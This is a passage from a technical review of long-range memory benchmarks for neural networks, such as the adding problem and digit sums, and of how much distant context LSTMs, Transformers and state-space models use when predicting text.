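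Outputting the sum digit by digit makes the task harder in one respect. If the network is missing one of the four digits, the units digit of the sum is equally likely to be any of the ten symbols. Storing the other three does not help predict it, just as knowing one bit does not help in the delayed XOR problem. A partial total does help predict the tens digit, which probably gets learning started. A network that output the sum as a single number would get partial credit throughout.

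### A memory that can rewrite itself

The modified LSTM is meant to address three weaknesses that Pulver and Lyu see in the standard one. The forget gate makes memory fade exponentially. The cells cannot exchange information without opening the gates that also control the network's input and output. And tanh passes almost no error signal back to a cell whose stored value is large.

Their design replaces the forget gate with a small layer inside the memory. Each cell computes a proposal $m_t$ from its own old content and that of its two neighbours, and a gate $s_t$ mixes the proposal with the old content:

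$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= \phi\big(w_1 \odot c_{t-1} + w_2 \odot c_{t-1}^{\text{left}} + w_3 \odot c_{t-1}^{\text{right}} + b\big)\\
c_t &= s_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-s_t) \odot m_t + i_t \odot g_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and the constant $b$ start at zero, so the proposal is also zero and the network begins as an ordinary LSTM with $s_t$ as its forget gate. For the curve $\phi$ they tried both tanh and a logarithmic function, which equals $\ln(1+x)$ for positive $x$ and mirrors it for negative $x$. At $x = 10$, the logarithmic function has a slope of 1/11, compared with about 8 × 10⁻⁹ for tanh.

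The results support the logarithmic curve more than the new memory. Replacing tanh with the logarithmic curve added 108 correct sums for the standard LSTM and 195 for the modified one. Changing the memory gave 44 fewer correct sums with tanh and 43 more with the logarithmic curve. Two samples of 10,000 sequences would differ by about 42 by chance, so neither memory result means much. On text prediction, the other test, the modified memory made even less difference.

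Pulver and Lyu also suspected that a GRU, which forgets old information as it writes new, would keep little evidence that a feature had occurred several times, but they did not test this on their task.

They point out that the long error path is easy to remove by training the network to output the running sum at frequent intervals. With a target after every image, the error from each digit has to travel back only about 28 steps. The network still has to hold the total for the whole sequence, but it no longer has to learn this from a single error signal at the end. They also suggest longer strips of images as a stricter test, because a network with a limited number of weights could not memorise the answers and would have to learn an addition procedure.

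### Do trained networks keep a running total?

A network can output the correct final sum without having tracked the partial sums. Cirik, Hovy and Morency (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Curriculum Learning for Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, examined the internals of LSTMs to see whether they track partial sums. In their task, Digit Sum, the network reads a sequence of digits and outputs the total as one number. The digits are given as symbols rather than images, so errors in image recognition can't affect the results. The training set has 1,000 sequences of each length from 2 to 20, and the test set has 200 sequences of 20 digits.

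The study compared four ways of ordering the same training data. Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones, and here shorter sequences count as easier.

- **Shuffled:** the network sees all lengths in random order. Cirik and colleagues ran this version ten times.
- **Sorted:** the network sees all the data in every pass, from short to long.
- **One-pass:** the network trains on the shortest group of sequences until it stops improving, and then moves to the next group without returning to earlier ones.
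- **Baby steps:** the network also starts with the shortest group, but adds each new group to the earlier ones.

To see what a network held partway through, they applied the final readout to the hidden state after every digit. The table shows the readings for one test sequence:

| Digits read | True running total | Baby steps | One-pass | Sorted | Shuffled, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
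| 5 | 18 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 39 | 40.5 | 32.2 | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| 15 | 65 | 67.8 | 87.4 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 82 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

All four networks end within 2 of the correct answer, although none would round to 82. The baby-steps network follows the running total closely, but the one-pass network's reading stays at 0 for the first six digits, overshoots to 87 and then falls while further digits arrive. The output passes through a rectifier, so a reading of 0 can stand for any negative number. Cirik and colleagues write that neither the one-pass network nor the sorted one shows any correlation with the running sum. This is too strong for the sorted network, whose readings rise almost in step with the total, though they run up to 12 too high in the middle.

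After ten digits, the ten shuffled runs had a standard deviation of 3.0, so a typical shuffled network was further from the running total than the baby-steps network. The shuffled column looks as good as baby steps because it averages the ten runs, which hides their individual errors.

The mixture of lengths probably explains much of the difference. If nothing in the input marks the end of the sequence, a network that trains on all lengths at once must be able to answer after any digit, which requires a running total. The short sequences then have much the same effect as the running-sum targets that Pulver and Lyu proposed. A one-pass network finishes training on the longest sequences alone, and that stage does not penalise wrong partial totals.

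Mixing sequence lengths also raises the baseline error, as varying the number of marks does in the adding problem. When lengths are spread evenly from 2 to 20, always predicting the mean gives an error of 698, and counting the digits would remove 87% of it. The test sequences all have 20 digits, so counting does not help on them and the baseline stays at 165.

Cirik and colleagues tried LSTMs with 2 to 512 hidden units. Baby steps gave consistently lower errors, including in networks with far fewer weights. The other training orders worked comparably well only when the network was a suitable size. A training set a tenth as large gave very similar results. Because the lags were at most 19 steps, this experiment is more a test of addition than of long-range memory.

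### Learning to read from totals alone

In the tasks with images, the network never receives labels for individual images, but it can still learn to read them because the average total depends on each digit. Among series of ten images with a 7 in a given place, the average total is 7 + 9 × 4.5 = 47.5, and with a 6 in that place it is 46.5. This difference of 1 is small compared with the variation from the other nine digits, which has a standard deviation of about 8.6, so it takes about 74 series to bring the uncertainty in the average down to 1. The noise then shrinks as the network learns to account for the other images.

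*Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) shows this learning without a recurrent network. A network that treats the images as an unordered set learned the sum of six digits with over 80% accuracy from 10,000 training sets, which implies at least 96% accuracy on each image if errors are independent. A comparison network that received the images side by side also eventually did well with three digits, but most of the 1,000 possible ordered combinations appeared in the training data. Six digits have a million combinations, too many for memorisation to work.

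Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, tested longer sums. Their network applies the same function $\phi$ to every element, adds the results and applies a second function $\rho$ to the total:

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{x} \phi(x)\Big)$$

The set network applies $\phi$ to each digit and adds the results, so for a digit sum $\phi$ only has to turn each digit into its value. *Deep Sets* trained this network, an LSTM and a GRU on at most ten digits, with similar numbers of layers and weights in all three. It then tested them on up to 100 digits given as symbols and up to 50 given as images, and counted an answer as correct if it rounded to the exact total. The set network did much better than both recurrent networks on the longer sums. It does not have to hold a total over time, so its success is not evidence about recurrent memory.

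Its errors on images match what misreading alone would produce. The best networks misread about 1% of these images, so the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, which is close to the error rate Zaheer and colleagues observed. Misreading therefore limits exact accuracy on long sums of images, however well a network adds.

### Sums longer than the training sums

Standard recurrent networks have trouble with sums longer than those in training because their outputs are bounded. A GRU's state is a weighted average of its old state and a tanh, so it stays between −1 and 1. An LSTM's memory cell can grow, but it reaches the rest of the network only through a tanh. If the training totals never exceed 90, the readout learns weights for that range, and a total of 4,500 is far outside it.

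Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, designed units to avoid the problem. Their neural accumulator, or NAC, multiplies its inputs by weights of the form

$$W = \tanh(\hat W) \odot \sigma(\hat M)$$

and applies no curve to the result. The product of the two functions lies between −1 and 1 and tends towards −1, 0 or 1, so the unit is biased towards plain adding, ignoring and subtracting, and nothing limits the size of the total. The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, adds a copy that works on logarithms and can therefore multiply and divide, along with a gate that chooses between the two.

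*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* first tested the NAC and the NALU on plain numbers. At each step the network received ten numbers and had to add up fixed groups of them over the whole sequence. All the networks learned this for sequences of 10 steps. At 1,000 steps, the LSTM's error was 96% of that of an untrained network, while the errors of the NAC and the NALU were practically zero. So the LSTM failed on longer sums even when it did not have to recognize digits.

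They then trained recurrent networks on series of ten MNIST images, with the sum due at the end, and tested them on up to 1,000 images. The table gives the average absolute errors that Trask and colleagues list, below those of two simple answers that use no information about the images:

| Answer or network | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 45 | 7.2 | 405 | 4,455 |
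| Answering 4.5 times the number of images | 7.2 | 23 | 73 |
| LSTM | 14.8 | 800.8 | 8,811.6 |
| GRU | 1.75 | 771.4 | 8,775.2 |
| Simple network, tanh | 2.98 | 20.4 | 200.7 |
| Simple network, rectifier | 19.1 | 182.1 | 1,171.0 |
| NAC | 1.42 | 7.88 | 57.3 |
| NALU | 5.11 | 26.8 | 248.9 |

The LSTM's errors are almost exactly twice those of always answering 45. The same factor appears in a companion task, counting how many images of each digit appeared. Always reporting one of each would give errors of 9 per digit at 100 images and 99 at 1,000, and the LSTM's printed errors are 18.2 and 198.5. The printed errors are therefore probably doubled, at least for this network, and the LSTM had probably learned only the average total. That would also explain why it got every test series of a single image wrong.

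The tanh network's reported errors on long series are also doubtful, because a network with a bounded state trained on totals up to 90 could hardly come within 200 of totals near 4,500.

The GRU did much better than the LSTM at ten images, which counts against Pulver and Lyu's suspicion that the GRU cannot accumulate, but it failed at 100 images. The simple network with a rectifier has no upper limit on its state, so the state can grow too large. On the counting task, its error at 1,000 images was 14 billion. An error of that size requires the state to grow by only about 2.4% per image.

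The NAC is the only network in the table that clearly added long series. Its error grew about 5.5-fold from 10 to 100 images and 7.3-fold from 100 to 1,000. Independent misreadings would partly cancel, so the error would grow about 3.2-fold each time, while a constant bias would make it grow tenfold. The NAC seems to have had both. At 1,000 images, the NALU did worse than guessing 4.5 per image, even if its true error was half the printed one.

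Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, repeated the sum of digit images with a stricter test. They also trained on ten images and tested on up to 1,000, but their loss covers the running total after each image, so the error never has to propagate back through many steps. They compared each network with a reference network that could already add correctly and only had to learn to read the digits. A network passed if its squared error was within the range expected from the reference runs.

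Some wrong solutions still passed under this rule. Without an extra penalty in training, some networks learned only to predict the mean, and these passed on very long series, so the success rate rose with length. The reference also makes errors on images, and these build up. If it overvalued each image by 0.1 on average, its squared error at 1,000 images would be about 10,000, compared with 8,250 for answering 4.5 per image. Madsen and Johansen say that predicting the mean is not a valid solution and that a sound network should succeed at every length.

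They also found the NALU unreliable. When adding parts of a list of 100 numbers, it reached a nearly exact solution in 14 of 100 runs, while the NAC, their own addition unit and an ordinary linear layer did so in all 100. They trace this to the gate between adding and multiplying, which settled on one or the other almost at random. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) also questions another of the original tests, in which an LSTM read a number written in words and passed its hidden state to a NALU. The NALU may have been decoding that state as well as calculating, so the result is weak evidence that the NALU can do arithmetic.

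### Adding long numbers with carries

Adding two long numbers digit by digit is different from a digit-sum task. In 398345 + 425098, each digit's contribution depends on its position, and the network has to line up the two numbers and pass carries from right to left.

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM with two layers of 400 cells on such sums, written as short lines of computer code. The network reads one character at a time and then writes the answer, starting with the leftmost digit. The numbers in the example begin with 3 and 4, but their sum, 823443, begins with 8 because of a carry. The network therefore has to work out the carries before it writes anything, and it must store whole numbers instead of one total. Two random nine-digit numbers contain about 60 bits, while the sum of 20 single digits needs fewer than 8.

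The network reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers, but this appears to be the share of characters it predicted correctly rather than the share of whole answers, since Zaremba and Sutskever put random guessing at one in twelve, the number of possible output symbols. They also made the test easier by using teacher forcing, which gave the network the correct earlier digits at each step even if it had predicted some of them wrong. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per character would make about 90% of the ten-digit answers fully correct.

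A network could also come close to 99% without learning the full procedure. Whether a carry arrives at a position depends on the pair of digits to its right. A pair that adds up to 10 or more always sends a carry, and a pair that adds up to 8 or less never does. Only a pair that adds up to 9, which happens a tenth of the time, depends on the digits further right. For long random numbers this gives:

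| Digit pairs to the right that the network considers | Share of answer digits it gets right |
|---|---|
| None | about 50% |
| One | about 95% |
| Two | about 99.5% |

Zaremba and Sutskever mention similar shortcuts, such as memorising all sums of two-digit numbers, and say they do not know how heavily their network relied on them. Their experiment could not show how much it did, because the test numbers came from the same distribution as the training numbers.

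The order of training also mattered here. Networks did far worse when the number of digits rose in steps, without mixing lengths, than when training also included sums of all lengths throughout. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on short numbers spreads them over its whole memory, then has to reorganize that memory when the numbers get longer. Cirik and colleagues found a similar weakness in one-pass training, although their networks had to store only a total.

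In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) gave the network a sequence of one to five numbers, each with up to five digits, at a rate of one whole number per step. After every number except the first, the network must output the digits of the running total. The lags are very short, so the difficulty is the arithmetic within each step. Graves let an LSTM update its state several times before moving to the next number. After each update a halting unit produces a value between 0 and 1, and the updates stop when these values add up to at least 0.99. With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three updates. It then passes on an average of the three states, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. A small penalty on the number of updates discourages unnecessary ones.

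These networks solved the task perfectly at every penalty Graves tried. In most of them, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits. The most efficient networks used about one more update for each additional digit, as in long addition on paper.

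## Passing the tests without learning to remember

If a network has low error on a sum task, its answer depends on the marked numbers or the digits, but training may not have taught it to hold them. Networks with random weights, fixed recurrent connections or no recurrence have passed tests of this kind.

### Guessing the weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called a task trivial if random search solves it quickly. Their search drew every weight at random between −100 and 100 and tested the network on 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 steps. It repeated this until one network classified them all correctly. The networks it found also classified all 100 test sequences correctly.

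In the two-sequence problem, the first input is 1 or −1, the rest are noise, and the network must report the first input at the end. Random search needed 718 draws of the weights on average, but only 22 for a network with three weights. In the parity problem, the network must report whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Random search needed about 2,900 draws with one hidden unit and 250 with ten hidden units that had no self-connections. The best published training methods had needed thousands of trials on both tasks, often on much shorter sequences.

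Random guessing easily solves these tasks because the exact weights hardly matter. Any large positive recurrent weight lets a tanh unit store one bit, and random search doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't matter that they vanish in such a unit. With weights this large, most units are fully on or fully off, so each random draw of weights gives a network that behaves like a machine with a few discrete states, and parity needs only two. A lag of 500 steps therefore does not make a task hard by itself.

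The adding problem needs precise weights. In the hand-built adder with one hidden unit at T = 500, a recurrent weight of 0.999 fails the original tolerance, so the weight must be within 0.001 of 1. At most one random draw in 100,000 meets this condition. The product of the input and readout weights must also be within a few percent of its correct value, which happens roughly once in 20,000 draws. Both conditions are met about once in two billion draws, before accounting for the remaining weights.

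Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, added cases where guessing does badly. When the first three inputs, rather than one, carry the class, guessing takes about 68,000 draws to solve the two-sequence problem, because the network must recognise a pattern as well as store one bit. Adding noise to the parity inputs raises the average from 2,906 draws to 41,400. A trained probabilistic model was faster than guessing on both.

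They recommend guessing weights at random as a first test of any new benchmark, and using tasks with real-valued or distributed inputs and outputs. They also note that a task solvable by guessing with one architecture can still be a useful test for another. If guessing fails, solutions are rare among random weights, but a network may still be able to reach one without learning its recurrent weights.

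### Recurrent weights that nobody trained

An echo state network has a large recurrent layer with random weights that never change. Training sets only the readout, by linear regression on the recorded hidden states, so no error travels back through time. Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, tried this on the tasks that Martens and Sutskever had used, five of which go back to the 1997 LSTM paper. The state update is

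$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where the leaking rate $\alpha$ sets how slowly the state changes.

For the adding problem, Jaeger used networks of 100 units, 300 training sequences and a minimum sequence length of 10,000 steps. Both marked numbers were in the first half of the sequence, so every lag was at least 5,000 steps. In 100 trials, each with a new random network and 1,000 test sequences, the largest error was 0.0034, below the tolerance of 0.04.

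Jaeger tuned a few settings by hand, usually in less than half an hour per task. At the "blind" level these were the number of units, the overall strength of the recurrent weights, the leaking rate and one scale for all inputs. The "basic" level allowed different scales for different kinds of input, such as the numbers and the marks. At the "smart" level Jaeger also built oscillating units into the recurrent matrix. The table gives the longest version of each task that the networks passed in all 100 trials:

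| Task | Length or delay | Units | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 10,000 | 100 | Blind |
| Multiplication | 1,000 | 300 | Basic |
| Delayed XOR | 1,000 | 100 | Blind |
| Order of two symbols | 1,000 | 50 | Basic |
| Order of three symbols | 1,000 | 100 | Basic |
| Recalling the first of many symbols | 1,000 | 150 | Blind |
| Copying 5 bits | 1,000 | 500 | Smart |
| Copying 20 bits | 300 | 2,000 | Smart |

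Regression avoids the obstacle that delayed XOR posed for the 1997 LSTM because it computes all the readout weights at once instead of improving them step by step.

The task of recalling the first symbol, which Jaeger calls "essentially trivial", turned out to need no recurrent connections between units. Jaeger's tuning led to a recurrent matrix of zeros and a leaking rate of one millionth, so each unit adds up its inputs. Each of the 100 possible symbols adds its own random vector to the state. With 150 units, these vectors are linearly independent, and the readout can pick out the two that appear only at the first step.

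The solution to the adding problem is fragile. The inputs have a scale of 0.01, where tanh is almost a straight line, and a linear network cannot multiply a number by its mark. The information about marked numbers must therefore come from the slight curvature of tanh, which contributes about 10⁻⁶ at that scale and about 10⁻⁹ after the leaking rate of 0.001. This estimate ignores the effect of the recurrent connections, but it fits the average size of the trained output weights, 1.6 billion. With weights that large, random disturbances of 10⁻¹¹ in the units would shift the answer by about 0.16, four times the tolerance. Few physical or low-precision systems could therefore use the network's memory, even though it passes the test.

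The shift network of Dobson and Ragni, which moves its contents down one slot at each step, also has a fixed recurrent matrix. Training sets only the weights that feed the first slot and the readout. The network solved the adding problem at lengths up to 2,000, although it needed more training sequences as the length grew. It failed when tanh replaced the original activation function, probably because the network applies tanh again at every shift. After 100 applications, 0.7 becomes 0.120 and 0.3 becomes 0.113, so the stored numbers are hard to tell apart.

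### Sums do not depend on order

Neither sum task requires recurrence, because shuffling the steps doesn't change the answer as long as each number keeps its mark. The target of the adding problem is $\sum_t m_t x_t$, where $m_t$ is the mark on the number $x_t$, and a sum is the same in any order. A network can therefore treat the sequence as an unordered set, as the set network in *Deep Sets* does with digits.

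Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, built such a network for the adding and multiplication problems. One layer turns each input pair into a vector $h_t$ without looking at any other step. A learned function $a$ gives each vector a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a(h_t))}{\sum_k \exp(a(h_k))}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

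The last two layers compute the answer from the average $c$. In the seven-step example, the ideal weights would be 1/2 at steps 2 and 5 and 0 elsewhere. The average of 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.75, and doubling it gives 1.5.

The error signal reaches every step through a single weighted average. Its strength at each step depends on that step's weight, not on how far back the step is, so it reaches a number at step 1 as easily as one at the last step.

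Raffel and Ellis trained networks with 100 units on each length and counted the epochs, of 100,000 sequences each, until all 1,000 test sequences were within 0.04 of the target. They compared the weighted average with a plain one:

| Minimum length | Adding, attention | Adding, plain average | Multiplication, attention | Multiplication, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
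| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 89.8% correct after 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 17 | 6 | 80.8% correct after 100 |

The plain average also solved the adding problem at every length, so the task doesn't require attention. Attention does little of the selecting here because its score passes through tanh, which limits a marked step to at most about 7.4 times the weight of an unmarked one. At 10,000 steps, the two marked steps together hold at most 0.15% of the weight. Most of the filtering must happen in the first layer, which can suppress unmarked numbers in the same way as the hand-built adder.

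When a single network had to handle sequence lengths from 50 to 10,000, the version with attention was 99.9% correct on adding and 99.4% on multiplication, while the version with a plain average was 77.4% and 55.5% correct. A plain average shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so the network has to infer the length and correct for it, which probably explains much of the gap.

Raffel and Ellis call the test "somewhat disingenuous" for a model that ignores order. Their network can't distinguish "X, Y" from "Y, X", so it can't solve the 1997 task of reporting the order of two symbols.

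### Convolutions and very long sequences

Networks that use the order of the inputs can also do without recurrence. A convolution computes each output from a fixed window of earlier values. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) tests a stack of such layers in which the spacing between the values doubles at each level, so the window grows exponentially with depth. The error passes back through the layers rather than through the time steps. The network must keep the raw inputs in its window, whereas a recurrent network can discard them.

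At T = 600, with about 70,000 weights per network, the convolutional network had an error of 0.000058 and a GRU had 0.000053. An LSTM stayed at 0.164, close to the 0.167 from always predicting the mean. Of the two networks that succeeded, only the GRU had to carry the numbers in a fixed-size state.

How far back a convolutional network's input extends is set before training. Romero, Kuzina and colleagues (2021) report in *CKConv* that a network with seven levels and windows of seven values solved the adding problem at 1,000 steps but not at 3,000. If each level has two convolutions, as in the design of Bai and colleagues, the network's input covers 1,525 steps, so at 3,000 steps it often excludes the first number to be added. Romero and colleagues replaced the fixed list of convolution weights with a small network that computes a weight for any distance, so the window can be as long as the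 sequence. Their network solved every length they tried, up to 6,000, without changes to its structure.

In *Paramixer*, Yu, Khalitov and colleagues (2022) tested attention models on sequence lengths from 128 to 32,768. The two marks could fall anywhere, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.04 of the original target. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 15.4%, and one that knew one of the two numbers exactly would score only 16%, so this measure hides partial learning.

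A direct path to the marked steps does not guarantee a pass. A standard Transformer, which has such a path through attention, was 99.94% correct at 1,024 steps but failed at 2,048. Performer and Nyströmformer, two approximations of attention that need less computation, failed at 8,192 steps and above. Paramixer, which links each step to others at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, was 100% correct at every length tested.

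The failures more likely come from training than from a limit on the complexity of the patterns that ordinary attention can represent, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues give. The adding problem needs only a very simple pattern, in which every position attends to the same two steps, but a model with a direct path to those steps must still learn that two marks among thousands of steps matter.

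Khalitov, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested longer sequences in *ChordMixer*. Their ChordMixer network shifts parts of its data by 1, 2, 4 and more steps between layers, so 21 layers are enough to connect 1.5 million steps. They drew the sequence lengths at random, and in the hardest setting half of the sequences had more than about 210,000 steps and the longest had 1.5 million. ChordMixer was almost 90% correct, and most of the other models ran out of memory. At a setting with a median length of about 26,000, Nyströmformer was more than 80% correct, although it had failed at 8,192 steps in the Paramixer tests, which the same four researchers ran. Failures at long lengths can therefore depend on the training setup as much as on the architecture.

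### What a pass can still prove

Passing is evidence that a network learned to assign credit over a long lag only if the architecture has no direct path from the answer to the marked steps, so that the error has to travel back through the states in between. The network must also have needed to learn its recurrent weights, because fixed ones can be enough to pass. The placement of the marks matters too, as the results for LSTMs trained with truncated backpropagation showed.

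Trained recurrent networks differ in how much they must learn in order to remember. The memory cells of the 1997 LSTM were designed to hold numbers, so training mainly had to teach the network when to open its gates, using an error signal that arrived hundreds of steps later. Networks whose recurrent weights start as the identity matrix, or that use chrono initialisation, also begin with nearly perfect storage, so their success mainly shows that they learned what to store.

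Kholodniak and Prokhorov's LSTMs with conventional starting weights are better evidence of learning to remember. Their cells could initially hold information for only a few steps, and training had to extend this to at least 100 steps before the networks could pass at T = 200.

Researchers can measure how much of a network's memory comes from its initialisation by freezing the recurrent weights, including those of the gates, at their initial values and training only the input weights and the readout. If the frozen network also passes, passing the test is not evidence that a network learned to remember, because the initial recurrent weights already provide enough memory.

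## How the sum tasks compare with text prediction

Recurrent networks have returned to language modelling in the last few years, partly because their cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes. Whether results on the sum tasks are relevant to such models depends on how closely text prediction resembles those tasks. The main differences are:

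| | Adding problem | Digit-sum task | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training scores the output | Once, at the end | Once, at the end | After every token |
| Useful inputs close to the scored output | None in the original form | The last few digits | Most of them |
| Precision of the memory | A real number to within a few percent | An exact total | A rough summary already helps |
| Life of a stored value | Until the end | Until the end, with an update at every step | Often short |

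(A token is a character, a word or a piece of a word, depending on the model.)

Text prediction scores every token, so a network can ignore distant information with little effect on its average loss. If one token in a hundred depends on something 300 tokens back, and a network without this information incurs 2 extra bits of loss on each such token, its average loss rises by only 0.02 bits per token. In the adding problem, a network that misses one of the two numbers still has half of the baseline error.

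The adding problem also requires more precise memory than text prediction. A text model that stores only the topic of an earlier paragraph can still give related words a higher probability. In the adding problem, a network that stores only whether each marked number was above or below 1/2 has a mean squared error of 1/24, or 0.042, about four times the common threshold for success.

### Small differences between networks on text

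Pulver and Lyu ran the same kinds of network on text as on digit sums, which allows a direct comparison. The text was a collection of Wikipedia articles with their markup, and the networks had to predict the next of 205 possible characters. After a first pass with sequences of 200 characters, Pulver and Lyu trained on sequences of 2,000. They then tested on the last 5% of the collection. The scores are in bits per character:

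| Network | One layer of 256 units | Two layers of 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, tanh | 1.893 | 1.742 |
| Modified LSTM, tanh | 1.892 | 1.733 |
| LSTM, logarithmic curve | 1.880 | 1.730 |
| Modified LSTM, logarithmic curve | 1.880 | 1.725 |

On text prediction, the losses of networks of the same size differ by at most 0.017 bits, or about 1%. Adding a second layer lowers the loss by about 0.15 bits, nine times as much. On the digit sums, the worst of the four networks made 20% more errors than the best. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because part of the loss on text comes from characters that no network could predict.

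The two-layer networks rank almost the same on both tasks. The modified LSTM with the logarithmic curve comes first, the standard LSTM with that curve comes second, and only the two tanh networks change places. But chance alone would produce agreement at least this close one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible rankings of four networks match a given ranking this well. Most of the agreement also comes from a single design choice, the logarithmic curve. And with one score per network, a difference of 0.005 bits could easily be due to the random starting weights.

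Pulver and Lyu also found that the forget gates often had negative biases after training on text. If the other inputs to the gate average out to zero, a cell with a negative bias keeps less than half of its content after one character and less than a thousandth after ten. They took this as a sign that networks often replace what they store when they predict text, and designed the digit-sum task partly for that reason. However, a cell with a negative bias can still hold a value if the hidden state keeps its gate open.

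Le and colleagues also compared networks on a billion words of text. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A network with a perplexity of 70 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely words. The LSTM reached 68.8. Two networks that started from the identity matrix reached 69.4 and 70.2, and two tanh networks reached 71.8 and 72.5.

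The networks rank in the same order on the adding problem, where the identity-started network kept up with the LSTM and the tanh network gave no good result beyond 150 steps. On text, the tanh network did only 0.06 to 0.08 bits per word worse, out of about 6.1. A network that fails completely at a lag of a few hundred steps can therefore do little more than 1% worse on text.

Strong memory can hurt performance. In a speech recognition test, Le and colleagues found that starting from the full identity matrix made training slow and sometimes unstable, and gave worse results. They suspected the network kept adding up old sound frames instead of attending to the current one. Multiplying the identity matrix by 0.01, so that a unit initially keeps 1% of its value at each step, solved the problem.

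### How far back the useful context reaches

Researchers can measure how much distant text a trained model uses by removing or scrambling that text at test time and recording how much the loss rises. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with LSTMs that predicted words. When the LSTM received only the nearest 150 words of newspaper text, or 250 words of Wikipedia, its perplexity was about 1% higher than with all the preceding text, which adds 0.014 bits per word to the loss. On average, the model used about 200 words of context.

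The LSTM used earlier words differently depending on how far back they were. Shuffling the words more than 50 positions back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with a random passage raised it. The LSTM was therefore sensitive to which words had occurred far back but not to their order. This is a little like a digit sum, which also ignores order, and a slowly fading total of word vectors could provide this kind of memory. Unlike a digit sum, though, the total would only need to be accurate enough to suggest a topic.

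How much context the LSTM needed also depended on the word. Context beyond the nearest 50 words did not help it predict common words, and context beyond the nearest 10 did not help with determiners such as "the", but rare words benefited from more than 200. Khandelwal and colleagues found that varying the number of steps in truncated backpropagation, the size of the network or the dropout rate changed the overall perplexity but not how it depended on context. The character models of Ke and colleagues likewise lost little when the error went back only 20 steps. Khandelwal and colleagues' test may overstate how much the LSTM depends on distant words, because the LSTM had never seen scrambled or shortened text in training.

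Newer and larger models get more out of distant text, though the gains remain small on average. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a study of speech recognition, summarises the earlier findings for attention-based models, whose perplexity stopped improving at about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and notes that larger models trained on internet text benefit from longer contexts. *Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-term Memory Access* (2025) gives figures for a recurrent model. The model is Mamba, whose state update is linear but has gates that depend on the input, and it has 370 million weights:

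| Text | Perplexity at 4,000 tokens | At 16,000 | At 64,000 | Total gain, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 17.92 | 17.38 | 17.30 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics papers | 4.24 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 0.14 |
| Computer code | 3.28 | 3.09 | 3.05 | 0.10 |

Making the text sixteen times as long thus improves prediction by 0.05 to 0.14 bits per token, and more than four fifths of that gain comes by 16,000 tokens. Papers and code gain more than books, perhaps because their writers define symbols and names once and reuse them much later.

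The same average gain can come from a few tokens gaining a lot or many gaining a little. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context individual tokens need. They took passages of up to 7,000 tokens from government reports, meeting transcripts and books, and kept only the tokens that a language model had predicted correctly and confidently. For each one, they gave the model just the preceding 32 tokens, then added more until it again gave the right token a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. For 75% to 80% of the tokens, 96 or fewer tokens of context were enough. The number of tokens that needed more than a given length of context fell as a power of that length. In long documents, each doubling of the length left between a quarter and a third as many.

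*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to contradict this. The perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as their context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, and at nearly every doubling more than 40% of the tokens became easier to predict. The two results are compatible because the studies used different measures. The 2024 study counted any improvement, however small, while Vakilian and colleagues checked only whether the right token was again clearly the model's top choice. They also left out the tokens that the model had got wrong, which may be the ones that most need distant information. When they required the whole probability distribution, not just the top choice, to be close to the one with full context, the advantage of short contexts became much weaker.

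Extra context can also help a model more on its training data than on new text. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) reports that a small attention model trained on simple stories predicted better with a longer context, but the gap between its training and test loss widened.

### Forgetting

Since most distant text is irrelevant to the next token, a recurrent text model has to get rid of old information. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measure how well models do this. They compare the model's prediction at position $T$ from the whole text with its prediction from only the tokens after position $t$:

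$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_{w} \big|\, q(w \mid x_{0:T}) - q(w \mid x_{t:T}) \,\big|$$

Here $q(w \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$. If the model gives "was" and "were" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 when it has the whole text, but 0.4 and 0.6 without the beginning, the value is 0.3. A value of 0 means that the beginning did not change the model's prediction.

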